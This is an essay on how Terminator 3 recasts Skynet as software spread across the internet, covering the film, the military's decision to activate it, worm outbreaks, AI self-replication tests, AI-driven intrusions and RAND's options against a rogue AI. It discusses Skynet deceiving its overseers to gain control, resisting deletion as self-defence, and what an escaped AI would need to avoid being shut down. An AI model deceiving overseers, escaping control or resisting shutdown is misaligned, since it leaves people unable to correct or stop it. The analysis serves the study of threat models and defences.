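# Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines and Skynet as software spread across the internet

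## The film and how it changed Skynet

*Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* is a 2003 science fiction action film, the third in the *Terminator* series. Jonathan Mostow directed it, and John Brancato and Michael Ferris wrote the screenplay from a story they developed with Tedi Sarafian. James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), was not involved.

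Skynet, the enemy throughout the Terminator films, is an artificial intelligence (AI) that the US military puts in charge of its weapons. It starts a nuclear war against humanity with an attack the characters call Judgment Day. Survivors led by John Connor then fight its machines for decades. Skynet sends robots called Terminators back in time to kill Connor or the people close to him before the war begins, and the human Resistance sends someone back to protect them.

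In the first two films, Skynet is an ordinary computer system with a physical location. In Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines, it is software that has spread across the internet, and the heroes find no central computer to destroy. The story rests on two ideas that people still debate about real AI. One is that an emergency can push officials into handing control to a machine. The other is that nobody can switch off a program that has no central computer.

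### The plot, as far as it concerns Skynet

John Connor (Nick Stahl) is in his early twenties and lives "off the grid" around Los Angeles. According to Terminator Wiki's fan-written entry *Terminator 3*, he has no fixed address, credit card or mobile phone, so that nobody can trace him. In the second film, he and his mother Sarah destroyed the research that would have led to Skynet, and August 29, 1997, the date set for Judgment Day, passed without a war. Sarah has since died, and John still doesn't trust the peace to last.

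The Skynet of the future cannot find John Connor in any database, so it sends a new Terminator, the T-X, to kill his future lieutenants. One of them, Kate Brewster (Claire Danes), works at an animal clinic and will become his wife and second-in-command. The Resistance sends an older Terminator (Arnold Schwarzenegger) to protect John and Kate. He tells John that the raid in the second film only delayed Judgment Day, which is now hours away.

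Meanwhile a computer virus is spreading, and its first signs are small. Musings of Middle-Aged Geek's *Terminator 3* (2023) describes barcode readers failing in a department store while Kate and her fiancé choose wedding gifts, and later a petrol station's till breaking down. Phones and television reception suffer too. Strictly, a virus copies itself by attaching to other programs or files, while a worm spreads over a network without a person's help. The characters say "virus", though what they describe behaves more like a worm.

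Kate's father, Lieutenant General Robert Brewster, heads Cyber Research Systems (CRS), the military developer that has taken over the Skynet project. His superiors press him to let Skynet into the defence networks to wipe out the virus, and he reluctantly agrees. The virus turns out to be Skynet, and the base's robots and drones soon start killing the staff.

Kate's dying father, Brewster, directs her and John to Crystal Peak, a bunker in the Sierra Nevada. John expects to find Skynet's system core there and end Skynet by destroying that one central machine. Instead, they find a decades-old fallout shelter for officials, with equipment too old to connect to modern networks. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Terminator 3* entry, Brewster lied to get them under a mountain before the missiles fly. Skynet has no core because it is distributed software, a program that runs on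 many connected computers at once, so losing some of them does not stop it. The missiles launch, and when frightened people on the radio ask who is in charge, John answers.

### Three Skynets compared

| | 1984 | 1991 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Defence computers "hooked into everything" | A military system that grows out of a new learning microprocessor | Software for strategic decisions and for protection against cyberattacks, spread over the internet |
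| Who builds it | Cyberdyne Systems, for the US nuclear and air defence commands | Cyberdyne Systems, which copies parts from the first film's Terminator | CRS, which works from Cyberdyne's patents |
| What makes it attack | It judges all people to be a threat | Its operators try to shut it down | Unclear; it strikes soon after the military connects it |
| How people might stop it | Win a long war and break its defence grid | Destroy the chip and the research before anyone finishes it | Remove it from every computer it runs on |

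Skynet's motive is the hardest detail to establish. Everything the 1984 film reveals about Skynet comes from Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future. Terminator Wiki points out that Reese grew up after Judgment Day, so his account of why it happened is second-hand. He says Skynet decided humanity's fate "in a microsecond".

The 1991 film is far more specific. Congress funds Skynet, which goes online on August 4, 1997, and takes over strategic defence from human decision-makers. It learns fast and becomes self-aware on August 29. Its operators panic and try to turn it off, which sets off the war. Skynet defends itself by firing at Russia, because it expects the Russian counterattack to destroy its enemies in America.

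The Skynet of the 2003 film has no obvious claim to self-defence, since nobody at CRS is trying to turn it off when it attacks. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction interprets the virus as a ruse by an already self-aware Skynet to get the military to grant it autonomy. Terminator Wiki leans towards the same reading and considers this Skynet more malicious than its predecessors. It also raises a second reading, in which the order to eliminate the virus amounts to an order that Skynet destroy part of itself, so the attack could be self-defence after all. It fairly criticises the film for never explaining how Skynet came to exist as a virus. The plot works under either reading, and the script doesn't settle which is right.

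The third film departs most from the other two in where Skynet runs, as the bottom row of the table shows. In the 2003 film, Skynet runs on the machines that the earlier Skynet only controlled through a network. The network connection itself was there from the start. Reese describes Skynet as "hooked into everything" in the 1984 film, and a defence computer that could not reach the missiles would have been no danger to anyone.

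Earlier Terminator works portrayed Skynet as a single computer controlling many machines. In the 1991 screenplay, as quoted in an essay hosted by the digital-art organisation Rhizome, Sarah Connor calls it "the computer that controlled the Machines". Five years later, Cameron gave Skynet a physical centre in *T2 3-D: Battle Across Time*, an attraction for the Universal Studios theme parks. Its system core sits inside an enormous silver pyramid with a giant liquid-metal guardian. A Terminator on the human side gets in and destroys the core, which destroys Skynet. John's plan in the third film is much the same, so anyone who had seen the ride had good reason to think it would work.

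An earlier comic book, *The Terminator: Tempest*, had already shown an attack on Skynet's centre failing. In the comic, the Resistance destroys Skynet's master control in 2029 and expects the rest of the defence network to collapse. According to Terminator Wiki, the separate complexes keep fighting because they need no leader and have nobody who could surrender. Those complexes were Skynet's own military installations, whereas the Skynet of the 2003 film never had a centre and much of the hardware it runs on belongs to other people.

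According to Terminator Wiki, CRS continued Cyberdyne's research from off-site backup files that the Connors' raid had missed. If this is right, the Connors failed to stop Skynet twice because copies existed elsewhere, first of the research and then of the finished program.

### How the ending came about

In interviews, Mostow explains the ending well but hardly explains the new Skynet. He told Starburst magazine for the film's twentieth anniversary that he left the producers' script unread for a couple of weeks, partly because he suspected that money was the only reason to make a third film. After reading it, he thought there was more story to tell, but he did not want to film this version. Sarafian's draft put John Connor in a dot-com company and included a female Terminator who could turn invisible. The producers offered to let Mostow change whatever he wanted as long as the enemy Terminator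 stayed a woman. He accepted, and in 2001 he brought in Brancato and Ferris, whom he knew from college, to rewrite the script.

Brancato (2009), in *how to beat twice dead horse*, describes an unused storyline, one of many ideas tried for the film, in which a Terminator plants a tiny robot in John's brain and turns him into an agent of Skynet. His wife, Kate, sends Schwarzenegger's Terminator back to kill him. The story ends with Judgment Day apparently prevented again and a piece of Skynet still in John's head. In the finished film, Judgment Day happens and Skynet is software spread across the internet.

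Mostow told Starburst that he could not remember when they settled on the opposite ending, only that it "sort of had to be". The characters spend the whole story talking about an event they want to prevent, and the best thing the film could do was let it happen. In 2003, when Fischer asked him in *Jonathan Mostow for "Terminator 3"* what the heart of the film was, he said it was John's coming of age. He was interested in a man who cannot tell whether he is the future leader of the world or a drifter with paranoid delusions. He does not discuss why Skynet became software in either interview.

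Skynet probably has no core in this film because of how the story ends. In the second film, released in 1991, the heroes win by wrecking a laboratory. For Judgment Day to arrive this time despite their efforts, the writers had to explain why another raid couldn't work, and a Skynet with no core gave them a reason. Edwards, in *'Terminator 3'*, a retrospective for Space.com, sees a more deliberate choice. The internet had become part of ordinary life between the second film and the third, and he thinks the writers saw what a constantly connected world would offer a hostile program. Both explanations are guesses from the finished film, and they are compatible.

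Mostow believed in test screenings but feared that a test audience would post the ending online. He instead showed the film to friends of friends, whom he could trust but who were distant enough to be honest. To keep the ending secret, he also asked the studio not to hold advance press screenings. He later thought this had limited the marketing department, and that word of a big surprise might have sold more tickets. He was unsure how such a bleak ending had been approved, but guessed that the film avoided the studios' usual rounds of notes because it was an independent production that they only distributed.

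### Earlier fiction about programs in networks

Novelists wrote about programs loose in a network well before the film. In John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), a fugitive programmer releases "tapeworms" into the data network that covers North America. The most powerful of them repairs any disabled part from copies stored elsewhere, and the authorities could remove it only by taking down the network. Computer scientists later borrowed the word "worm" from this book. Brunner's worm is a tool of the man who wrote it, however, and Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) comes closer to Skynet. A student writes a program to break into other computers, and it spreads from one mainframe to the next over telephone lines, driven by a need for more storage and a fear of detection. Eventually it becomes conscious and contacts him.

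Most features of the 2003 Skynet already appear in these two books. The film's own contribution was to apply the idea to a famous villain with a nuclear arsenal, for an audience that by then used the internet every day.

### Reception and the later films

The film cost about $187 million and earned $433 million worldwide. Reviews were generally favourable but seldom warm. On Rotten Tomatoes, 70 percent of about 200 reviews are positive, and the site's summary calls the film "a welcome addition" that falls short of the second. A. O. Scott of *The New York Times* thought it essentially a B movie, "loud, dumb and obvious". Cameron called it great when it came out, but said after the fourth film that he preferred the two he had directed.

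The ending has aged better than the rest of the film. Edwards considers most of the film a retread of Cameron's work, but thinks the last half hour is the best thing in the series since Cameron left. Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek also calls it a middling sequel, but says one of its more intriguing ideas is a Skynet that nobody can destroy by blowing up one factory, server or chip. Both were writing two decades later, when AI was in the news, which probably made the ending more compelling.

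Edwards also complains that the later films never dealt with the twist. That is mostly true of their plots, although nearly all of them keep parts of the idea. The television series *Terminator: The Sarah Connor Chronicles* (2008–2009) discards the third film's events, but in one episode another AI suspects Skynet has already infiltrated 60 percent of the world's computers.

*Terminator Salvation* (2009) takes place in 2018, during the war. Skynet now directs a worldwide network of machines from fortified factories and research sites, so the heroes again have physical targets to attack. They destroy its base in San Francisco, but most of the network survives. The Resistance also obtains a radio signal that seems to deactivate Skynet's machines. Skynet leaked the signal on purpose and uses it to find and kill the Resistance's commanders.

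*Terminator Genisys* (2015) starts a new timeline in which Skynet is an operating system, Genisys, that will link all internet devices. The public is waiting for its release, so this Skynet doesn't need a virus to get onto people's computers. The heroes stop it before it goes online. The film also brings back the core, and in its version of the future war the Resistance destroys one inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado.

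*Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), which Cameron produced, ignores every film after the second. In its timeline, the Connors' raid worked and Skynet never existed. Instead, an AI named Legion, designed for cyberwarfare, turns on humanity. The film drops the distributed Skynet but keeps the third film's bleaker claim that wrecking one laboratory only postpones the war.

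## Why the military switches Skynet on

General Brewster at first refuses to connect Skynet to the defence networks. A few hours later he connects it on orders, because a computer virus has left the country unable to see an attack coming.

### The activation, step by step

When Brewster first appears at CRS, an aide tells him that the virus has infected about half of the civilian internet, along with minor military systems such as payroll and inventory. The main defence networks are still clean. The Pentagon has proposed letting Skynet search every system and destroy the virus, which the aide expects to take minutes. Brewster compares this to going after a fly with a bazooka. He objects that a single computer system would control everything from satellites to missile silos during those minutes, and he would rather keep people in the loop. According to the fan-written site TV Tropes, in David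 Hagberg's novelization he also knows that Skynet can think for itself and privately wonders whether it could become a threat to humanity.

By his next scene the virus has breached the firewalls. Guidance computers at Vandenberg, an air force base in California, have crashed. An early-warning station in Alaska is down, half the satellites are sending garbled signals, and CRS has lost contact with the missile silos and submarines. The staff cannot trace the virus because it keeps growing and changing. They know of no enemy attack, but they could not detect one.

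Brewster then takes a phone call from a man he calls "Mr. Chairman", which makes the caller the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces. Some plot summaries, including those in *The Future of War* (McInnes, 2019) and the fan-written Warner Bros. Entertainment Wiki, instead say that the president presses Brewster. This is an easy mistake to make because the caller wants back control of "my military", as a president might put it. A real chairman could not give this order on his own authority, because US law makes him an adviser and bars him from commanding any forces. Orders go from the president through the defence secretary to the commanders.

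The chairman has heard from CRS staff that Skynet will destroy the virus. Brewster warns him that, once connected, Skynet will be in control of the military. The chairman asks whether Brewster will be in control of Skynet, and when Brewster says he will, the chairman tells him to go ahead. Brewster's answer is hard to defend, because he had doubted that Skynet was ready and has learned nothing reassuring about it since. Only the consequences of refusing have changed.

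Skynet runs at 60 trillion calculations a second and passes through the firewalls into the missile and submarine networks. Within moments the operators lose control of their systems. John, Kate and their Terminator arrive just too late, and John tells Brewster that Skynet is the virus. The Terminator says the nuclear attack will begin in an hour.

The killing at the base starts almost as soon as Skynet is switched on, but Skynet may not have ordered it. Terminator Wiki attributes the attack on the staff by CRS's T-1 robots to Skynet's activation. TV Tropes attributes it to the T-X, which can take over other machines by injecting them with microscopic robots. The film supports the second account, since the T-X gets to the robots before they open fire. The massacre is therefore poor evidence of what the newly connected Skynet would have done alone. Skynet itself spreads, locks out its operators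 and launches the missiles.

### The argument for handing over control

Nobody in the film sets out the whole case for activation. The chairman's order needs five premises:

1. The virus spreads and changes too fast for human defenders.
2. Skynet can remove it.
3. Skynet needs full access to the defence networks to do so.
4. Waiting is more dangerous than connecting Skynet by mistake.
5. The virus and Skynet are separate things.

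The staff's failure to trace or contain the virus is good evidence that they cannot stop it. Skynet has never done this job before, so the chairman has only the confidence of the engineers who built it as evidence that it can remove the virus.

Nobody questions the demand for full access or asks whether Skynet could begin with the payroll system, where a mistake would do little harm, and work towards the missiles. Nobody proposes disconnecting the networks that are still clean, although disconnection is the usual first response to malicious software. The Pentagon used a version of it in 2008, when it banned external flash drives after an intrusion into its networks, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon computer networks attacked*. The software, agent.btz, copied itself onto any flash drive plugged into an infected computer, so the ban blocked the route it used to spread. Brewster's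 superiors instead join all their networks together through one program.

If a catastrophic attack would be about equally bad either way, connecting Skynet makes sense only if it is less likely than waiting to lead to one. The loss of radar and satellites does raise the risk of waiting, though perhaps by less than the chairman fears, because an enemy would have to notice the loss and then gamble that American submarines could not retaliate. The chairman seems to treat the risk of connecting Skynet as close to zero, on Brewster's word.

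The argument fails because it assumes that the virus and Skynet are separate. The virus is Skynet, so the failures that persuade the chairman to connect Skynet are also his best reason to leave it disconnected. Every radar station the virus disables is evidence that Skynet is already acting outside CRS's control, so whatever raises *p* also raises *q*.

When CRS orders Skynet to remove the virus, nobody there intends to threaten it or knows that Skynet is the virus, but Skynet could not obey without erasing most or all of itself. TV Tropes therefore oversimplifies in saying that this Skynet, unlike the one in Terminator 2, cannot claim self-defence.

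### What Brewster could have found out

CRS had Skynet's code and could presumably capture copies of the virus, so its engineers could have compared the two. A program that keeps rewriting itself is hard to match, but long stretches of shared code would have been alarming. The engineers could also have searched network records for unexplained traffic leaving Skynet's machines shortly before the first infections.

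According to Terminator Wiki, CRS connected Skynet to the civilian network well before the military one, and Skynet became self-aware on the civilian network. If that is right, CRS knew that a learning program had access to the internet, and should have suspected it early when something there began to behave as if it were learning. The film doesn't show how Skynet got onto the internet.

Brewster would have learned little from a trial run unless Skynet had failed or refused. If CRS had isolated one infected network and told Skynet to clean it, a Skynet that wanted wider access could have deleted its own copy there and passed. Brewster would then have known that Skynet could remove the virus, but not whether Skynet was the source of it or, in fact, the virus itself.

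All of these checks take hours or days, and Brewster has only minutes by the time the chairman calls. He had a better opportunity in the earlier scene, when the virus had not yet infected the main defences and he was still resisting the Pentagon's plan. Nobody at CRS seems to use that time to find out where the virus came from.

### Did Skynet plan the emergency?

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction treats the virus as a ruse. If it is, Skynet works out what its overseers fear, creates it, and waits for them to ask for help. McInnes also treats the virus as manipulation. In many plot summaries, the virus is instead Skynet becoming conscious as it spreads. The damage is then a side effect of a program copying itself into machines that were doing other work, and the officials mislead themselves by assuming that an outsider is to blame.

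The two explanations call for different safeguards. A careful investigation would probably have exposed an accident, since nobody was hiding anything. But if Skynet was deliberately deceiving the military, the investigators would have been relying on computers it could alter.

Under the deception reading, Skynet needs permission even though the virus can already blind satellites and cut off missile silos. A reasonable explanation is that breaking a system is much easier than operating it. A program that can jam the link to a silo still cannot send a launch command that the missile will accept, and Skynet may need the access Brewster gives it to do that. Viewers on TV Tropes' *Headscratchers* page similarly argue that Skynet held back until it had full control of the military's own computers. The outbreak also fits this reading, since the virus stays in payroll and inventory while Brewster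 is merely reluctant, then hits the systems whose loss is most likely to change his mind.

In his closing narration, John says that Skynet had already spread into millions of servers by the time it became self-aware. If he is right, Skynet cannot have consciously started the virus as a trick. His account isn't conclusive, because he is working out what happened after the fact, and the Terminator confirms that Skynet is self-aware without saying when it became so.

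TV Tropes gives a third explanation, in which the T-X releases the virus soon after arriving from the future. Skynet's activation would then be caused by a machine that it later builds. The T-X does connect to a computer by imitating a modem's tones over the phone, but on screen it uses the connection to look up its targets.

The dialogue best fits a virus that at first spread without a plan. Skynet could still have become self-aware partway through and deliberately worsened the crisis to get the access it wanted. No line rules this out, and it would explain why the worst failures come last. But no scene shows Skynet planning anything, so the popular description of the virus as a trap is an inference.

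### Could malware launch American missiles?

In the film, one connection gives Skynet control of the missiles, whereas the real system has people at several points. Only the president can authorise the use of US nuclear weapons. He needs nobody's agreement, although he would normally consult advisers first. He proves his identity with codes from a card that he or an aide keeps close by. The Pentagon's command centre, or a backup, then sends a coded order to the crews, who check it against codes they keep under lock. For missiles in silos, two officers in a launch centre turn their keys together, and a second launch centre normally has to do the same.

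Malicious software would therefore have to fool the crews with a forged order, or bypass them and command the missiles directly. The equipment's age has given some protection against both. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that one system that sends messages to the nuclear forces still ran on a 1970s IBM computer with eight-inch floppy disks. The Air Force has since replaced the disks, and newer equipment brings more software and more connections to defend.

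Isolating a network from the internet doesn't fully protect it either. In 2010 William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, confirmed that the 2008 infection had begun with a flash drive in a military laptop and had spread to classified systems. Nothing in his account suggests that it reached the nuclear forces.

False information could cause a disaster more easily than a forged launch order. In November 1979, a training exercise running on a live warning computer made it look as though the Soviet Union had launched a mass attack. The following June, a faulty chip produced false reports of incoming missiles. Both times, officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found no sign of an attack. The virus in the film makes that check harder because it disables the radars and satellites themselves. Without launching anything, it changes what the chairman believes about the danger, and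 he and Brewster switch Skynet on.

### Automatic defence and human control

The idea that computer attacks move too fast for people to respond has had supporters outside the film. In a 2014 interview with *Wired*, Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), described an NSA programme called MonsterMind. He said it would scan internet traffic for the patterns of a foreign cyberattack and block the attack automatically, and that it could also strike back with no person involved. Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through other countries, so an automatic counterattack could hit an innocent country. He also said the programme would require the NSA to monitor nearly all private communications entering the United States.

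The public evidence for MonsterMind is mostly Snowden's description, and he never suggested that it would control weapons. But his objection that automatic retaliation depends on correctly identifying the attacker also applies to the film. Brewster's staff cannot identify their attacker, and they hand the counterattack to Skynet, which is the attacker.

US policy on nuclear weapons is stricter. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Defense Department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning systems as well as launch controls. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written summary of their meeting. A month later, Congress added a statement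 of policy that military AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The agreement with China leaves open whether human control means that a person approves each strike or only that a person once approved the system that chooses the strikes. Brewster's activation of Skynet would satisfy the looser version, because a general warned of the risk, his superior heard the warning, and the two of them made the decision without help from any machine.

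## Could software with no core be shut down?

In his closing narration, John says that Skynet was running on "ordinary computers in office buildings, dorm rooms, everywhere". He concludes: "There was no system core. It could not be shut down."

The missing core defeats John's own plan, which was to destroy one machine. It doesn't defeat every other plan. To get from "no core" to "could not be shut down", he needs five premises:

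1. Copies of Skynet run on a great many ordinary computers.
2. No copy is essential to the rest.
3. Defenders cannot remove copies as fast as new ones appear.
4. Switching off the computers, or the networks that join them, takes too long or costs too much.
5. The scattered software can still act as one.

"Shut down" could also mean either deleting every copy of a program or stopping it from doing harm. Deleting every copy is much harder, and stopping the harm would be enough for people under nuclear attack.

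### What a small program could do in 2003

On January 25, 2003, five months before the film opened, a worm called Slammer, or Sapphire, spread around the world in about ten minutes. Moore, Paxson and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak from traffic on networks they monitored in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). The worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. It was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph, and fitted into a single packet of data. Each infected machine sent that packet to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies.

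In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one copy would reach 75,000 after about 16 doublings, or less than two and a half minutes. The outbreak slowed because the copies were soon competing for the same connections, but it still reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Moore and colleagues counted about 75,000 infected addresses, which they considered a minimum. The worm carried no destructive instructions, but the congestion alone led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

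Many network operators were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which is quick by ordinary standards. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic, which is also the Pentagon's argument for using Skynet.

So new copies can spread faster than defenders can remove them, at least for ten minutes. Over the following days, the defenders had the advantage. Slammer existed only in a computer's working memory, so a restart erased it, and Microsoft's patch for the flaw, available since the previous July, kept it from returning. The worm could also infect only machines with that flaw, so it eventually ran out of new targets.

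A better-designed worm could have been much harder to remove. Moore and colleagues pointed out that it might stop scanning after ten minutes and lie dormant on 75,000 machines, many of which nobody would ever identify. It might also use the same channels as ordinary web traffic, so blocking it could do more damage than the worm itself. Skynet would presumably both lie dormant and use those channels.

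### Why a large AI model is harder to scatter

The Slammer worm was only 376 bytes and could copy itself in one packet, but a program that small cannot plan a war. The AI models that can do difficult intellectual work are enormous, mostly because of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Running a model on another computer requires copying its weights there, and sending 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours.

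Running the model on office computers is harder still. If the weights took up 1 terabyte, for example, and each infected computer could spare 0.5 gigabytes of memory without its owner noticing, one copy would need 1,000 ÷ 0.5 = 2,000 computers.

A language model writes one word-piece (a short word or part of a longer one) at a time, and the calculation for each word-piece has to pass through the whole model in order. If that takes 2,000 steps from one computer to the next, at 50 milliseconds per step, each word-piece takes 100 seconds, and an answer of 300 word-pieces takes more than eight hours. The computers could work on many questions at once, which would raise the total output, but each answer would still take hours.

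A model split into 2,000 pieces, each on a different computer, is also fragile. If each computer is on and connected 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 2,000 are available together about two billionths of the time. Storing every piece on three computers raises that to about 99.8 percent, but requires 6,000 computers per copy of the model. Even that estimate is optimistic, because offices tend to switch off their computers at the same hour.

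| Where the model runs | Memory available per machine | Machines per copy | Time per word-piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office computers | 0.5 gigabytes | 2,000 | 100 seconds |
| Powerful home computers | 16 gigabytes | 63 | About 3 seconds |
| A server built for AI | More than 1,000 gigabytes | 1 | A fraction of a second |

Data centres change the result because they hold machines like those in the last row. One server with eight recent AI chips can have more than a terabyte of fast memory, enough to hold the whole model. Data moves between the chips in microseconds, compared with 50 milliseconds across the internet. An AI that needed to think quickly would therefore try to run in data centres rather than on computers in dorm rooms.

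Running in data centres would help the software's opponents, because a data centre has an address, an owner and a power supply that somebody can cut. Defenders would still have to find the right servers among thousands of data centres, and a program running on a stolen customer account may look like any other customer's work. But that is a far smaller job than searching every office and bedroom in the world.

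John's description also mixes two designs. If every computer holds a complete Skynet, losing one hardly matters, but the program must be small enough to fit on each machine. If a single Skynet is spread across all of them, it can be too large for any one computer, but it depends on the connections between its parts. The film gives Skynet the advantages of both. A real system might combine them by keeping small programs on many machines and a large model in a few places, and malware has already moved in that direction.

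### Copying itself and breaking in

Self-replication means that an AI system copies itself to another computer and runs there without human help. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of tests for this ability. RepliBench divides self-replication into obtaining money and computing power, obtaining the model's weights, starting a copy on new hardware, and keeping that copy running. The institute tested five models on its 86 tasks, which fall into 20 groups.

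The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent in 15 of the 20 groups when it had ten attempts at each task, and in nine groups on the hardest versions. The models could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy weights out of lightly protected systems. They struggled to pass the identity checks some companies require and to set up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that none of the five models posed a credible threat of self-replication.

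Those models are long out of date. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute put success on its self-replication tests at about 60 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023. Success on separate tasks still overstates the chance of completing the whole job. An agent that passed each of four stages 60 percent of the time would get through all four only about 13 percent of the time, though it would need to do so only once.

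An AI that nobody is willing to host also has to break into computers, and the newest evidence on this is stronger. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the AI Security Institute on December 1, 2026, describes tests of OpenAI's models on the hardest simulated company network its researchers had built, with no deliberately planted route into it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first model to complete its simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

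Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The conditions favoured the models, because the institute had disabled their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave them a head start. Slammer spread around the world in about a thirtieth of that time, but it exploited only one flaw. These models found their own routes, so a single repair would not have stopped them. AI intrusion has also happened outside simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

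The test measured intrusion and did not require the models to copy their own weights into the network and run there. Criminals have found a way to avoid copying weights by using models that other people are already running. In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an AI agent built to do this. In *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, Fadilpašić (2026) writes that the agent has a "Skynet mode". The name refers to the series in general, although the 2003 Skynet is the closest match.

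Symantec's researchers found the agent with a honeypot, a decoy that imitates an unprotected AI service. Poireault (2026) reports in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* that the decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests, and that the researchers captured the agent's full instructions in the summer. The agent searches the internet for exposed AI models and uses them to plan its attacks, so strangers pay for the computing. It has about 74 tools, including some for stealing passwords and managing networks of infected machines. Its operators designed it to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including installing cryptocurrency miners and reinfecting machines.

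The decoy didn't run any of these tools, so the captured instructions show what the operators intended, not whether they succeeded. There are many models to hijack. Sysdig (2026), another security company, cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed servers in more than 130 countries running Ollama, a program for hosting AI models. In June, its own researchers watched an attacker use an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool.

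This arrangement matches much of what John describes. The part that spreads can be small, the computation happens on other people's computers, and losing any one of them hardly matters. But it is still a criminal's tool for making money, and the owner of an exposed server can remove it from the scheme by requiring a password.

### Breaking up a network without deleting it

Police have already beaten malware that had no central server. Gameover ZeuS was a network of between 500,000 and a million infected computers that criminals used to steal banking passwords. The machines passed instructions directly to one another, so investigators had no central server to seize. In 2014 the FBI and its partners in other countries fed false contact details into the network so that the infected machines connected to servers the investigators controlled. The criminals lost control of the malware while it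 was still on people's computers.

The scattered copies of Gameover ZeuS had to stay in touch, and investigators exploited this by sending them false messages. Skynet's copies would also have to communicate if Skynet is to act as one. But it would be a much more capable opponent than a fixed program, because it could notice the false messages and change how its copies recognise each other. Gameover ZeuS therefore shows that some software without a core can be stopped, but we don't know whether the same approach would work against a clever AI.

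*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from those in which it is "impossible". John treats Skynet as impossible to stop, but most of his evidence, including the computers in offices and dorm rooms, shows only that stopping it would be extremely costly.

### Switching off the internet, and other last resorts

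Writing for RAND, an American policy research organisation, Vermeer (2025) estimated some of those costs in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He assumed an AI that had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. He considered only global measures that the United States might take quickly and alone, and he expected none of them to be reliable.

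One option is to shut down the internet, which has no central switch either. Vermeer examines three methods:

- **Routing.** Network operators announce which addresses they can reach through a system called the border gateway protocol. If all the large backbone companies withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Most of those companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up new routes through systems it controlled.
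- **The domain name system.** This converts website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of the twelve are American. Other computers keep stored copies of the records, so most lookups would go on working for about a day, and an AI could simply use the numerical addresses.
- **Physical connections.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

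Each method would also disrupt banks, emergency services and much else, and none would remove the AI from the computers it already occupies. People would have to organise its removal afterwards without the internet.

A second option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, producing an electromagnetic pulse that can burn out electronics. Vermeer estimates that one detonation would produce a strong enough field over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The damage is hard to predict because buildings block part of the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding, which is roughly what many data centres are, cuts the field to a tenth. Other nuclear powers would probably mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate, which could cause a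 nuclear war like the one in the film.

The remaining option is to fight the AI with other software. Vermeer imagines "digital vermin", programs that multiply and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer AI" that tracks it down and deletes it, which is the job CRS gives Skynet in the film. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, though they remain speculative. A hunter/killer AI could use whole data centres while its target scavenged for computing power. But it would need to be strong enough to win and still remain under human control, and he doubts that anyone can guarantee both.

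Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and thinks they would probably be better where defenders can identify specific targets. If a large model can only run quickly in data centres, such targets should exist, so his pessimism is less decisive than it first appears. It applies best to an AI that can do serious damage with small, widely scattered copies, or one that has spread through so many data centres that nobody can cut them all off in time.

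Preparation would help too, because companies and governments that had agreed on a plan beforehand could act together within hours. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends stronger protection for model weights, since an AI that cannot copy its weights cannot move to other computers. Defenders also need to know what is attacking them. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played the president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who was responsible, which Brewster's staff fail to do.

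John and Brewster have about an hour before the launch and no plan. Even the attack on the domain name system would take a day to have its full effect. John is therefore right in the limited sense that nobody could have removed Skynet from the world's computers in time. But cutting Skynet off from the missiles would have been enough to prevent Judgment Day, and the software in dorm rooms and elsewhere could have been removed later.

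### Would Skynet destroy itself?

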